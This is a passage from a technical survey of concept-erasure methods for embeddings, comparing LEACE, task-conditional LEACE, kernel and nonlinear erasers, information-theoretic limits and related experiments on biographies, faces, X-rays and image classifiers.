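Belrose and colleagues prove that this edit also minimises the change under every other norm that comes from an inner product, so the developer does not have to decide which coordinates matter most. If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.

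With two classes whose means differ by δ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves each point parallel to the line between the class means, by a distance proportional to the score that a least-squares regression would use to predict the class.

The developer needs concept labels to estimate these matrices but not to apply the edit to new inputs. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, also derived the smallest edit of any form that can be applied without using the input's label. It replaces the linear score with the probability of each class given x. That probability is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and the edit still equalises only the means. An edit that uses each input's own label can be smaller, but it may add nonlinear information about the label.

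### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the covariance matrix of all the data is diagonal, with variances 4 and 1. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which moves the means to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The direction to project out is therefore the diagonal (1, 1). Doubling the first coordinate again then gives

r(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁ − x₂, −0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂).

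Both class means move to (0, 0). The mean squared change is 2.5, half of the total variance of 5. Projecting straight along the line between the means, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues do, also equalises them, but the mean squared change is 3.4. LEACE changes the points less because the theorem specifies only which direction the edit must delete, not where the points must land.

INLP does worst in this example. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(1, 0.5) = (0.25, 0.5), so the first round removes the direction (1, 2), although the means differ along (2, 1). The class means still lie 0.67 on either side of zero after this round. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, so none of the data is left.

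After LEACE, every point lies on one line, and its position depends only on t = 0.5x₁ − x₂. The mean of t is zero in both classes and its variance averages 2 across them, but the two variances can differ. If t is Gaussian with variance 0.8 in one class and 3.2 in the other, a reader that uses only the absolute value of t identifies the class correctly about 66% of the time, as in the earlier example of two groups of loan applicants.

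### Removing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same kind of BERT embeddings of biographies. Of the three methods they compared, only LEACE reduced a linear reader's accuracy on gender exactly to chance with a small edit, although RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

They then looked at a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Its true-positive gap for nurses, for example, is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom it classifies as nurses. LEACE reduced the average gap over all professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the linear classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, reversing almost two thirds of LEACE's reduction in the gap.

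This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men overall, but not for female and male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that INLP can guard a dataset of many professions as a whole while gender remains readable among the nurses alone. They therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. On biographies encoded with BERT, 300 such classifiers reduced the average gap from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

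### Erasing part of speech at every layer

After an edit to one layer of a network, later layers can still rebuild the concept from any nonlinear information that remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer.

1. Run the training texts through the network up to the first layer, and fit LEACE to the activations.
2. Edit the activations, and pass the edited versions to the next layer.
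3. Fit a new LEACE edit to what that layer receives, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers, so edits fitted to the original network's activations might miss the concept in the edited network.

In a first experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from BERT at one layer at a time and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had little effect before layer 8, with its largest effect at layer 11. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had their largest effect at layer 6. An earlier study that relied on INLP may therefore have mistaken general damage to the model for the effect of removing part-of-speech information.

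They then scrubbed seven language models at every layer. The table gives each model's average loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older eraser that projects straight onto the remaining directions without whitening. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
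| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that LEACE does less collateral damage than SAL, and that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The claim about damage is secure, since LEACE had the lower loss in all seven models. The claim about part of speech is less secure, because three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context, which suggests that scrubbing damaged more than their handling of grammar. The control removed as many directions, chosen at random, but these probably carry much less of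 the variance, so the control edits were smaller.

Scrubbing can also be numerically unstable because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen vectors. In the two-dimensional example, it lengthens vectors along (1, −2) by 25%. At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with SAL's projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have grown. The mixture still equalises the means because both methods do.

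The experiment measured only the models' loss. Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing still needs tests on narrower concepts, with measures of behaviour.

### Three readers of the same face embeddings

He and colleagues measured what different readers recover after LEACE on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". In each of 85 pairs of attributes, they treated one as the task and the other as sensitive. Four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) turned each photograph into 768 numbers, from which LEACE erased the sensitive attribute. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained each reader on edited embeddings of a second set, and tested it on a third.

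A linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, for every pair and every encoder. On new people, a linear attacker averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. A neural network with two small hidden layers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

Most of the sensitive information therefore remained. He and colleagues also gave the attackers the task label and measured how well they ranked people with the same label. Their advantage over chance was 91.5% to 97.3% as large as on the unedited embeddings.

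### Sampling error

The linear attacker has small success on new people because the eraser uses only an estimate of the difference between the class means. Let δ be the true difference, in whitened coordinates, and let ξ be the sampling error in the estimate. The eraser removes the direction of the estimate, δ + ξ, with a projection R, so R(δ + ξ) = 0. The true difference that remains is therefore Rδ = −Rξ, which consists entirely of sampling error and does not grow with the strength of the original signal.

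With d coordinates and n fitting examples, of which a share p have the attribute, He and colleagues estimate the squared length of this remainder as (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). For Gaussian classes, a linear reader that knew its exact direction would reach an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A real attacker does worse, because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

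Each CelebA eraser was fitted on about 93,000 images. For 768 coordinates and an attribute that half the people have, the formula gives 0.55, which is consistent with the measured values. Reducing it to 0.51 would take about 2.4 million images. Rare attributes are harder to erase because the number of positive examples, np, limits the precision. Developers who have labels for the data they are about to release can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser to exactly those embeddings.

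### Equal means overall or within each task class

The second finding of He and colleagues concerns a task and a sensitive attribute that are statistically associated. Their medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute is whether a chest tube is visible, because a tube reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

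A hospital might want equal means in two senses. Under overall equality, images with and without a tube have the same average embedding. Under equality within task classes, the two averages match among patients with a pneumothorax and, separately, among patients without one. He et al. prove that both can hold only if the embeddings lose all linear information about the diagnosis.

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average edited embeddings with and without a pneumothorax, and suppose that each average is the same for images with a tube as for images without one. Images with a tube then have the overall average 0.88μ₁ + 0.12μ₀, and images without a tube have the overall average 0.11μ₁ + 0.89μ₀. These differ by 0.77(μ₁ − μ₀). Overall equality requires this difference to be zero, so μ₁ = μ₀, and by the equal-means theorem no linear reader can then predict the diagnosis better than a constant guess. In general,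 the factor is β, the difference between the pneumothorax rates with and without a tube, and the conflict arises whenever β is not zero. Luo and Ren's theorem on domain adaptation has the same structure, with the domain in place of the tube.

The conflict can harm patients. Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, with or without a tube. Making the overall average equal for images with and without a tube then requires removing a difference of 0.77. If the edit does this by lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77, a treated pneumothorax scores 0.23 on average, which is hard to tell from the average of 0 for a healthy lung without a tube.

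A stronger eraser does not remove the conflict. If the edited embedding is fully independent of the tube but still contains information about the diagnosis, anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from the embedding.

Information can also remain within task classes when β is zero. In the first section's example of four points (±1, ±1), the class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Suppose the task is the sign of the first coordinate, which is independent of the class. Among the points where that coordinate is positive, the second coordinate is +1 in A and −1 in B, so a linear reader given the task label identifies the class every time.

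### Chest tubes in released X-ray embeddings

He and colleagues encoded the X-rays with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, and erased tube status with LEACE. The edited embeddings passed two standard audits. The first fits a linear probe to the eraser's own data, and its AUROC was 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. The second compares how well tube status can be predicted from the embeddings and from the diagnosis alone. The best attacker on the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis, so the embeddings appeared to reveal nothing about tube status beyond what the diagnosis does.

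Within the diagnosis groups, however, an attacker identified tube status with an AUROC of 0.771. The second audit missed this because it mostly compared patients with different diagnoses. LEACE had made those comparisons harder, which lowered the overall score and hid how well an attacker could still identify tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the means within each task class without requiring them to be equal overall. It uses the LEACE formula, but Q projects onto two whitened directions, one for each diagnosis group's covariance between embedding and tube status. It requires both task and attribute labels, but only for fitting. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

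| Reader | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube status, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube status within diagnosis groups, combined attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube status within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear diagnostic reader's performance by 0.176 and the neural network's by only 0.021. The loss was mainly in linear readers, the only ones the guarantee applies to. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the loss and barely changed what attackers could read within the diagnosis groups.

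Most of the loss in accuracy was on treated patients. The linear reader's AUROC for separating a treated pneumothorax from a healthy lung without a tube was 0.949 originally, 0.614 after LEACE and 0.887 after TC-LEACE. For an untreated pneumothorax, it was 0.886 originally, 0.808 after LEACE and 0.854 after TC-LEACE. Diagnostic classifiers are known to use chest tubes as a shortcut, so some of the original accuracy was not worth preserving. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without a tube, where the shortcut doesn't help.

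A hospital can estimate this loss before it edits anything. Suppose the diagnostic score is normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups, and separates the two diagnoses by Δ standard deviations whether or not there is a tube. After LEACE, the AUROC for a treated pneumothorax against a healthy lung without a tube is then Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). The untreated patients' original AUROC of 0.886 gives Δ/√2 = 1.21, so with β = 0.77 the predicted AUROC is 0.61. On the CelebA pairs, a version of this calculation that uses only the unedited embeddings explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the linear readers' loss. On the X-rays it overestimated the loss, predicting 0.146 against a measured 0.128.

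The evidence for TC-LEACE is narrow. The medical result comes from one pair of labels, and only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers directly to the released embeddings, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Sampling error therefore explains much of what linear attackers recovered on new patients, but not all of what they recovered after LEACE. On CelebA, TC-LEACE cut the loss by about two thirds in the third of pairs with the strongest association. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

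Neither method stops a nonlinear attacker. A third defence, which uses each patient's tube label to subtract the tube's fitted effect, made the attack more successful, raising a neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944.

### Linear classifiers with more than two answers

A downstream classifier's predictions can also expose a hidden concept. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this depends on how many different labels the classifier can predict, as the first section described for a four-way classifier.

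A yes-or-no linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. Anyone who sees only its answer can keep it, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these is also a linear rule, so a linear reader could have applied it to the vectors directly.

This argument fails when the classifier has more answers to choose from. A softmax classifier divides the space into several regions and assigns each point to one of them. Someone who sees the answer can group regions that do not touch, which a single flat boundary cannot do. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a set of flat boundaries cuts the data into regions that each contain only one class, some softmax classifier with one answer per region reveals the class almost completely. This holds even if the vectors are perfectly guarded against linear readers.

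Processing a vector can make information about the concept usable by a linear reader, even though it cannot add any. Earlier work on INLP overlooked this and assumed that a final linear layer could not recover an erased concept. The last layer of a language model is a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so the model's choice of word could reveal a concept even if its average raw scores do not.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In experiments with pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to leak it. For more than two possible answers, the researchers tested only classifiers trained to leak. The refitted profession classifier of Belrose and colleagues chose among many professions, so its larger gap may be partly a leak of this kind, but linear information within each profession could produce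 the same result.

### When the only reader is linear

LEACE is a good choice when a developer controls everything that happens to the embeddings. For example, a company might run one logistic regression on frozen embeddings to choose whom to interview, and never release the vectors. A neural network might easily recover an applicant's gender from the embeddings, but the company doesn't use one on them. After LEACE, men and women in the fitting data have the same average score, however the company retrains the regression, and the company doesn't need to ask new applicants for their gender.

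Against this reader, a nonlinear eraser would damage the vectors more without adding protection. INLP would remove dozens of useful directions, and RLACE would need a slow search to find an edit of about the same quality. For two groups, LEACE removes one dimension and needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate without storing the embeddings.

The company would still have to check who gets invited, because equal average scores do not imply equal invitation rates, as the mirror-image example showed. The fitting sample must also be large compared with the number of coordinates. Finally, the company should decide which kind of equality it wants. If it wants equally qualified men and women to receive the same average score, and qualifications are associated with gender in its data, it should use the task-conditional version, and the overall averages for men and women will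 then differ.

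## Erasers built to stop nonlinear readers

A company that publishes embeddings can't control which classifiers other people train on them, and a neural network can usually recover a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear readers. Several recent methods try to stop nonlinear readers too. They replace LEACE's closed-form solution with a search or training, and most of them lose more of the information that other tasks need than LEACE does.

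### Equal means after a nonlinear map

Kernel erasers equalise class means after a fixed nonlinear feature map φ, the kind used in the maximum mean discrepancy. If φ(x) = (x, x²), classes with equal means of φ(x) have equal first and second moments of x. With a Gaussian kernel, equal means match all moments, and a program can measure the distance between the means without listing the features.

Early kernel erasers applied a feature map φ and then deleted directions from its output, as linear erasers do with ordinary vectors. Suppose x is always 0 in class A, and −1 or +1 with equal probability in class B. The features (x, x²) have class means (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the eraser deletes the second feature. But the first feature remains, and a reader that squares it identifies the class every time. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and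 Boddeti, 2026) notes that such erasers stop only readers that are linear in the chosen features, unless φ makes the data approximately Gaussian.

Newer methods edit the vector before applying φ and require the classes to have equal means afterwards, so in this example they would have to change x itself. The choice of kernel still matters. In the first section's example with equal third moments, one class takes the values ±1 and the other −√2, 0 and √2. Both classes have the same means for the features (x, x²), so an eraser with a quadratic kernel would change nothing, although a polynomial of degree 4 separates the classes perfectly.

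A Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)) does detect the difference, but its sensitivity depends on the width σ. With σ = 1, the squared distance between the two feature means is 0.036. With σ = 5, it is less than one millionth, although the classes still don't overlap. An eraser trained with the wide kernel would treat the classes as matched, and a reader with a narrower kernel could then separate them.

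### Density matching with a projection

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that gives the classes the same distribution. They measure the difference between the class distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, as Lee and colleagues did for fair PCA.

1. Choose the number r of directions to keep, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
2. Project the vectors and compute the squared discrepancy between the classes. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth to twice the typical distance between points.
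3. Adjust U by gradient descent to reduce the discrepancy, with a penalty ‖UᵀU − I‖² that keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1.
4. Replace the result with the nearest exact projection.

The method works much better after first projecting out the directions LEACE identifies. On BERT embeddings of biographies, with 150 directions kept, a neural network predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy without this step and 55.9% with it. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that reducing the discrepancy does not explicitly force the class means to agree, so the method alone has difficulty removing a strong linear signal.

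Every density-matching row in the table includes the LEACE step. The tweets are labelled as African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for race, and the task is to predict sentiment. Always guessing the majority class would give 53.5% accuracy for gender and 50% for race.

| Data | Edit | Dimensions left | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender, profession) | None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
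| | LEACE | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| | Density matching | 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| | Density matching | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Tweets (race, sentiment) | None | 300 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| | LEACE | 299 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| | Density matching | 75 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| | Density matching | 15 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

On word embeddings, accuracy at predicting gender was 96.3% after LEACE and 51.8% after density matching with 125 of 300 dimensions, where chance is 50%. The embeddings' similarities correlated with human ratings of word similarity at 0.70 before erasure, 0.69 after LEACE and 0.64 after density matching.

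All these readers were small neural networks trained for at most 20 passes over the data, so stronger readers might recover more. On the tweets, the projection also did worse than two older methods that edit the vectors with a neural network, both of which reached 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the projection being linear. If a concept is encoded nonlinearly, a projection may have to discard many dimensions to hide it.

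### Obliviator and the cost of each stage

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, can apply nonlinear transformations to the space as well as project it. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of two variables. For n examples, the estimate is trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L hold the kernel similarities between pairs of examples for each variable, and H subtracts the means. With Gaussian kernels, the true value is zero only if the variables are independent. For a concept with two classes, HSIC is proportional to the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the classes.

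Each round has two steps.

1. Train a small neural network to transform the vectors. Its loss is the HSIC between the output and the concept, minus weighted HSIC terms between the output and what it should preserve: the original vectors, the vectors from the previous round and, if available, the labels of a task.
2. Find the nonlinear features of the output that covary most with those things, among features that have zero covariance with the concept. Keep the strongest ones as the input to the next round.

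After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained new readers for the concept and the task. They reported the highest concept accuracy among ten readers (three neural networks and seven SVMs with a Gaussian kernel). On BERT embeddings of biographies and tweets, Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, while the best older method in each comparison left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues did not test LEACE, but in Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment, gender could still be read with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE, 45 points above chance.

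The loss of sentiment accuracy depended on how closely race and sentiment were associated in the data. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasing race from tweets. In the skewed data, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

| Race accuracy reached | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data (%) | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data (%) |
|---|---|---|
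| Before erasure | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 57.8 |

LEACE left race accuracy at 84.5% and sentiment accuracy at 75.7% on Saillenfest and Lemberger's balanced version of the tweets. With balanced data, Obliviator removed far more of the race information than LEACE did and lost less than one point of sentiment accuracy.

The last few points of concept accuracy also took the most computing time to remove. On the biographies, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

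### Small steps along the data

Avitan and colleagues take a different approach to preserving information. They assume that natural representations lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space, and that an edit does less damage if it moves each vector along this surface. Their method, MANCE, repeats the following steps for 60 rounds.

1. Train a neural network to predict the concept, and renew it every eight rounds.
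2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Compute the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies along those local directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Shrink the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving the vector by at most 10% of its average distance to its neighbours.

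MANCE++ applies LEACE first, then deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's views). Each concept has a control task, such as predicting profession when the concept is gender. The table shows how far above chance a new neural network's accuracy stayed, averaged over the settings in which control accuracy fell by no more than the stated limit.

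| Method | Points above chance, at most 1 point of control accuracy lost | Points above chance, at most 3 points lost | Settings at chance, at most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE, then two covariance directions | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Matching means and covariances was enough to remove sycophancy, but not the other two concepts. After LEACE and the deletion of two covariance directions, a new network predicted sycophancy with 56.3% accuracy, against 56.0% for always guessing the majority class. After the same two steps, accuracy was still 14.8 points above chance for gender and 11.5 points above chance for safety. MANCE++ reduced these margins to 1.0 and 0.2 points.

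The zeros in the table are somewhat optimistic because, for each setting, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with test accuracy closest to chance among those within the 3-point limit. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy is about one point, so some rounds will land near chance by luck. They also used only one kind of reader, a network with a hidden size of 128. Their figures for Obliviator are inconsistent, since one table lists all 39 settings as within the limit and another lists only 13.

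A similar test used image embeddings of celebrity faces and erased each of 40 attributes in turn. LEACE and two other older methods left the erased attribute predictable at 4 to 7 points above chance. When the control tasks were the five attributes most correlated with the erased one, MANCE++ stayed within the 3-point limit for 34 attributes and Obliviator for 15.

To test the assumption about the curved surface, Avitan and colleagues removed the restriction to local directions, which left the concepts detectable at 6 to 10 points above chance. This evidence is weakened by a second change, since the unrestricted version also used one step size for every vector instead of a limit based on each vector's neighbours. MANCE is also slow. Fitting and applying it took about eight minutes in one setting, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and each new input requires a search through the stored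 original vectors.

### Reconstruction plus independence

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an encoder network to turn the representation X into a code Z of 512 numbers. A decoder network is trained to reconstruct X from Z and the concept label C. The training loss is the mean squared reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between Z and C. Since the decoder gets the concept from the label, the code doesn't need to contain it.

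A short calculation shows why reconstruction is the right goal. Let H denote entropy, the uncertainty about a variable measured in bits, and let I(X; Z) be the number of bits that Z reveals about X.

1. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so learning C as well as X reveals nothing more about Z. Hence I(X; Z) = I(X, C; Z).
2. The chain rule splits this into I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C), and the first term is zero if Z is independent of C.
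3. The second term equals H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

H(X | C) depends only on the data, so the code Z keeps the most information when Z and C together determine X, as they do when a decoder can reconstruct X perfectly from them. Simai and colleagues add that maximising HSIC, as Obliviator does to preserve information, is not equivalent to maximising the information kept. Multiplying Z by a constant changes its HSIC under a fixed kernel but not the information it contains.

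The theorem assumes that X is a one-to-one function of the concept C and a second variable U, which contains everything else and is independent of C. If reconstruction and independence are both perfect, the code Z keeps all the information in U and no reader can recover C from it. The assumption fails for the biographies, where gender and profession are associated. In a simulation that made one of U's three coordinates increasingly dependent on C, a neural network stayed near chance at predicting C. The code lost more of that coordinate as the dependence grew, but kept the other two.

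On BERT embeddings of the biographies, the method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues did not test LEACE, but Saillenfest and Lemberger reported that it left gender accuracy at 98.6% and profession accuracy at 79.8%. The new method's profession accuracy was therefore about six points lower than LEACE's, but it removed almost all of the gender information that LEACE left readable.

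The readers in this comparison were networks with five hidden layers and were stronger than Saillenfest and Lemberger's. But Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method. With embeddings from a small LLaMA model, their method kept 81% profession accuracy, and gender accuracy was still about 63%.

The decoder can also steer a model when given a concept label other than the true one. Replacing a language model's final hidden states with decoded ones ruined its text, because reconstruction errors built up from word to word. Simai and colleagues instead decoded each state with the non-toxic and toxic labels, then added the difference between the two results to the original state. This reduced the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text was only slightly less predictable to the unedited model. But the steered state still contains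 the original one, so the erasure theorem doesn't cover it.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Perfect erasure alone is always possible, because an eraser can map every input to the same point. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive it. They assume finitely many possible representations, each of which occurs in only one concept group. If the output Z is independent of the concept A, then

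I(X; Z) ≤ H(X | A).

The calculation by Simai and colleagues has the same ceiling. Suppose two equally common groups each contain two equally likely vectors, x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. Identifying a vector takes 2 bits, or 1 bit if its group is already known. An eraser can reach this 1-bit ceiling by sending x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another.

Chowdhury and colleagues hypothesise that an eraser can reach the ceiling only if the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. This holds for an eraser without randomness. To lose nothing within a group, it must send different vectors in that group to different outputs. Within each group, every output then has the same probability as the vector it came from, so any difference between the two lists would reveal the group.

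If x₃ and x₄ have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the ceiling on the information kept is 0.91 bits. For unequal groups, Chowdhury and colleagues use a random map that gives every group the same output probabilities, often matching those of one group. With two equally likely outputs, the eraser always sends x₄ to the second output, and sends x₃ to the first output with probability 2/3 and to the second otherwise. This hides the group but keeps only 0.66 bits.

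They conclude that unequal groups cannot reach the ceiling, but a random map with a third output can. It sends

- x₁ to output 1,
- x₂ to output 2 or 3 with equal chance,
- x₃ to output 1 with chance 2/3 and to output 2 with chance 1/3,
- x₄ to output 3.

The outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both groups. The output and the group together identify the vector, so the map keeps the full 0.91 bits. Equal lists of probabilities are therefore necessary only for erasers without randomness.

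The number of bits kept is also a poor guide to usefulness. In the first example, pairing x₁ with x₄ instead of x₃ would keep just as many bits. But if the vectors encode biographies, one pairing might put male nurses with female nurses, while the other might put them with female lawyers and make profession much harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues' interval example from domain adaptation has the same ambiguity.

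On synthetic data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that LEACE kept much of the original information but left the concept readable, while two nonlinear erasers hid the concept but lost much of the other information. Their own map reached the ceiling when the groups had equal probabilities. On real word and text embeddings, it leaked less than LEACE and kept about as much information as the nonlinear erasers. For these embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applied exactly.

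### Readers that nobody has tried

The experiments in this section used finite lists of readers, and even if every reader on a list fails, another might succeed. Akbari and colleagues saw this when they tested a single-stage eraser with a deeper network. Their neural-network readers performed at chance, but an SVM was right about 80% of the time. After they compressed the edited vectors with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, so the information had been there before compression and the networks had failed to learn to use it.

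An attacker may also know the edit and be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested an affine map that gives toxic hidden states the mean and covariance of non-toxic ones. A new reader detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after the edit, but with 84.9% after the map was inverted, close to the 86.8% for unedited states. Their own method produces decoded states that can't be inverted this way, but a reader still detected toxicity in them with 77.1% accuracy, well above the 50% chance level.

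Akbari and colleagues tried to answer the objection without testing ever more readers. They checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit the concept labels of its own training examples. Its training accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the classes overlapped. They acknowledge that a flexible enough reader could memorise any finite set of distinct points, so the check depends on how flexible the reader is.

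Measuring dependence directly, as HSIC does, avoids training a reader. If the true HSIC under a Gaussian kernel is zero, every reader must fail. But a small estimate from a finite sample is much weaker evidence, because a wide kernel can give a value near zero even for classes that don't overlap. Simai and colleagues' theorem also covers every reader, but only if training achieves perfect independence, which they say it may not.

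Avitan and colleagues say their results are measurements under a fixed test procedure and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Such measurements are most useful to a developer who knows roughly what readers and how much labelled data an attacker will have. Someone who publishes embeddings permanently can't know either, because future attackers may have better readers and more data.

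## Training image classifiers after class means and covariances are equalised

Most of the erasers described so far edit vectors from a trained network, and the test is whether a new probe can still detect the concept in them. A stricter test is to edit the raw images and train a whole network on them from scratch, so that every layer can adapt to whatever information the edit leaves. In this section's experiments, the concept Z is the class the network has to predict, such as ship or frog. If an edit removed all information about the class, the network would do no better than chance.

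The theorems don't guarantee that equalising class means and covariances will stop a deep network from learning the classes, because a deep network is neither a linear nor a quadratic classifier. But networks tend to use means and covariances early in training and higher-order statistics later. Equalising the means and covariances might therefore remove the signal a network needs to start learning.

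### The bias towards simple statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They conjecture that any parametric model trained on a classification task with SGD distinguishes its inputs using increasingly high-order statistics as training progresses.

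They first analyse a single neuron that learns to separate two equally common classes, by expanding its training dynamics in powers of the weights.

1. The lowest-order term moves the weights in the direction of m, the difference between the class means.
2. The next term turns them towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical classifier.
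3. Terms of third order in the weights bring in fourth moments, which turn the weights further, towards the best possible boundary.

The neuron's boundary stays flat throughout, so the neuron does not learn a more complex function. The only change is in which statistics set the boundary's direction. If an editor equalises the class means, m becomes zero and the directions in the first two steps disappear.

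This calculation does not extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by experiment. They replaced each class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with samples from a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance. For about the first 50 training steps, a convolutional network trained on these samples classified real photographs as accurately as the same network trained on real photographs. With two sets of more realistic synthetic images, which also captured higher-order statistics, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The bias towards learning simpler statistics first also appeared in a vision transformer. It appeared in a network pre-trained on another image dataset too, so random initial weights do not explain it.

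### Grafting one class's moments onto another

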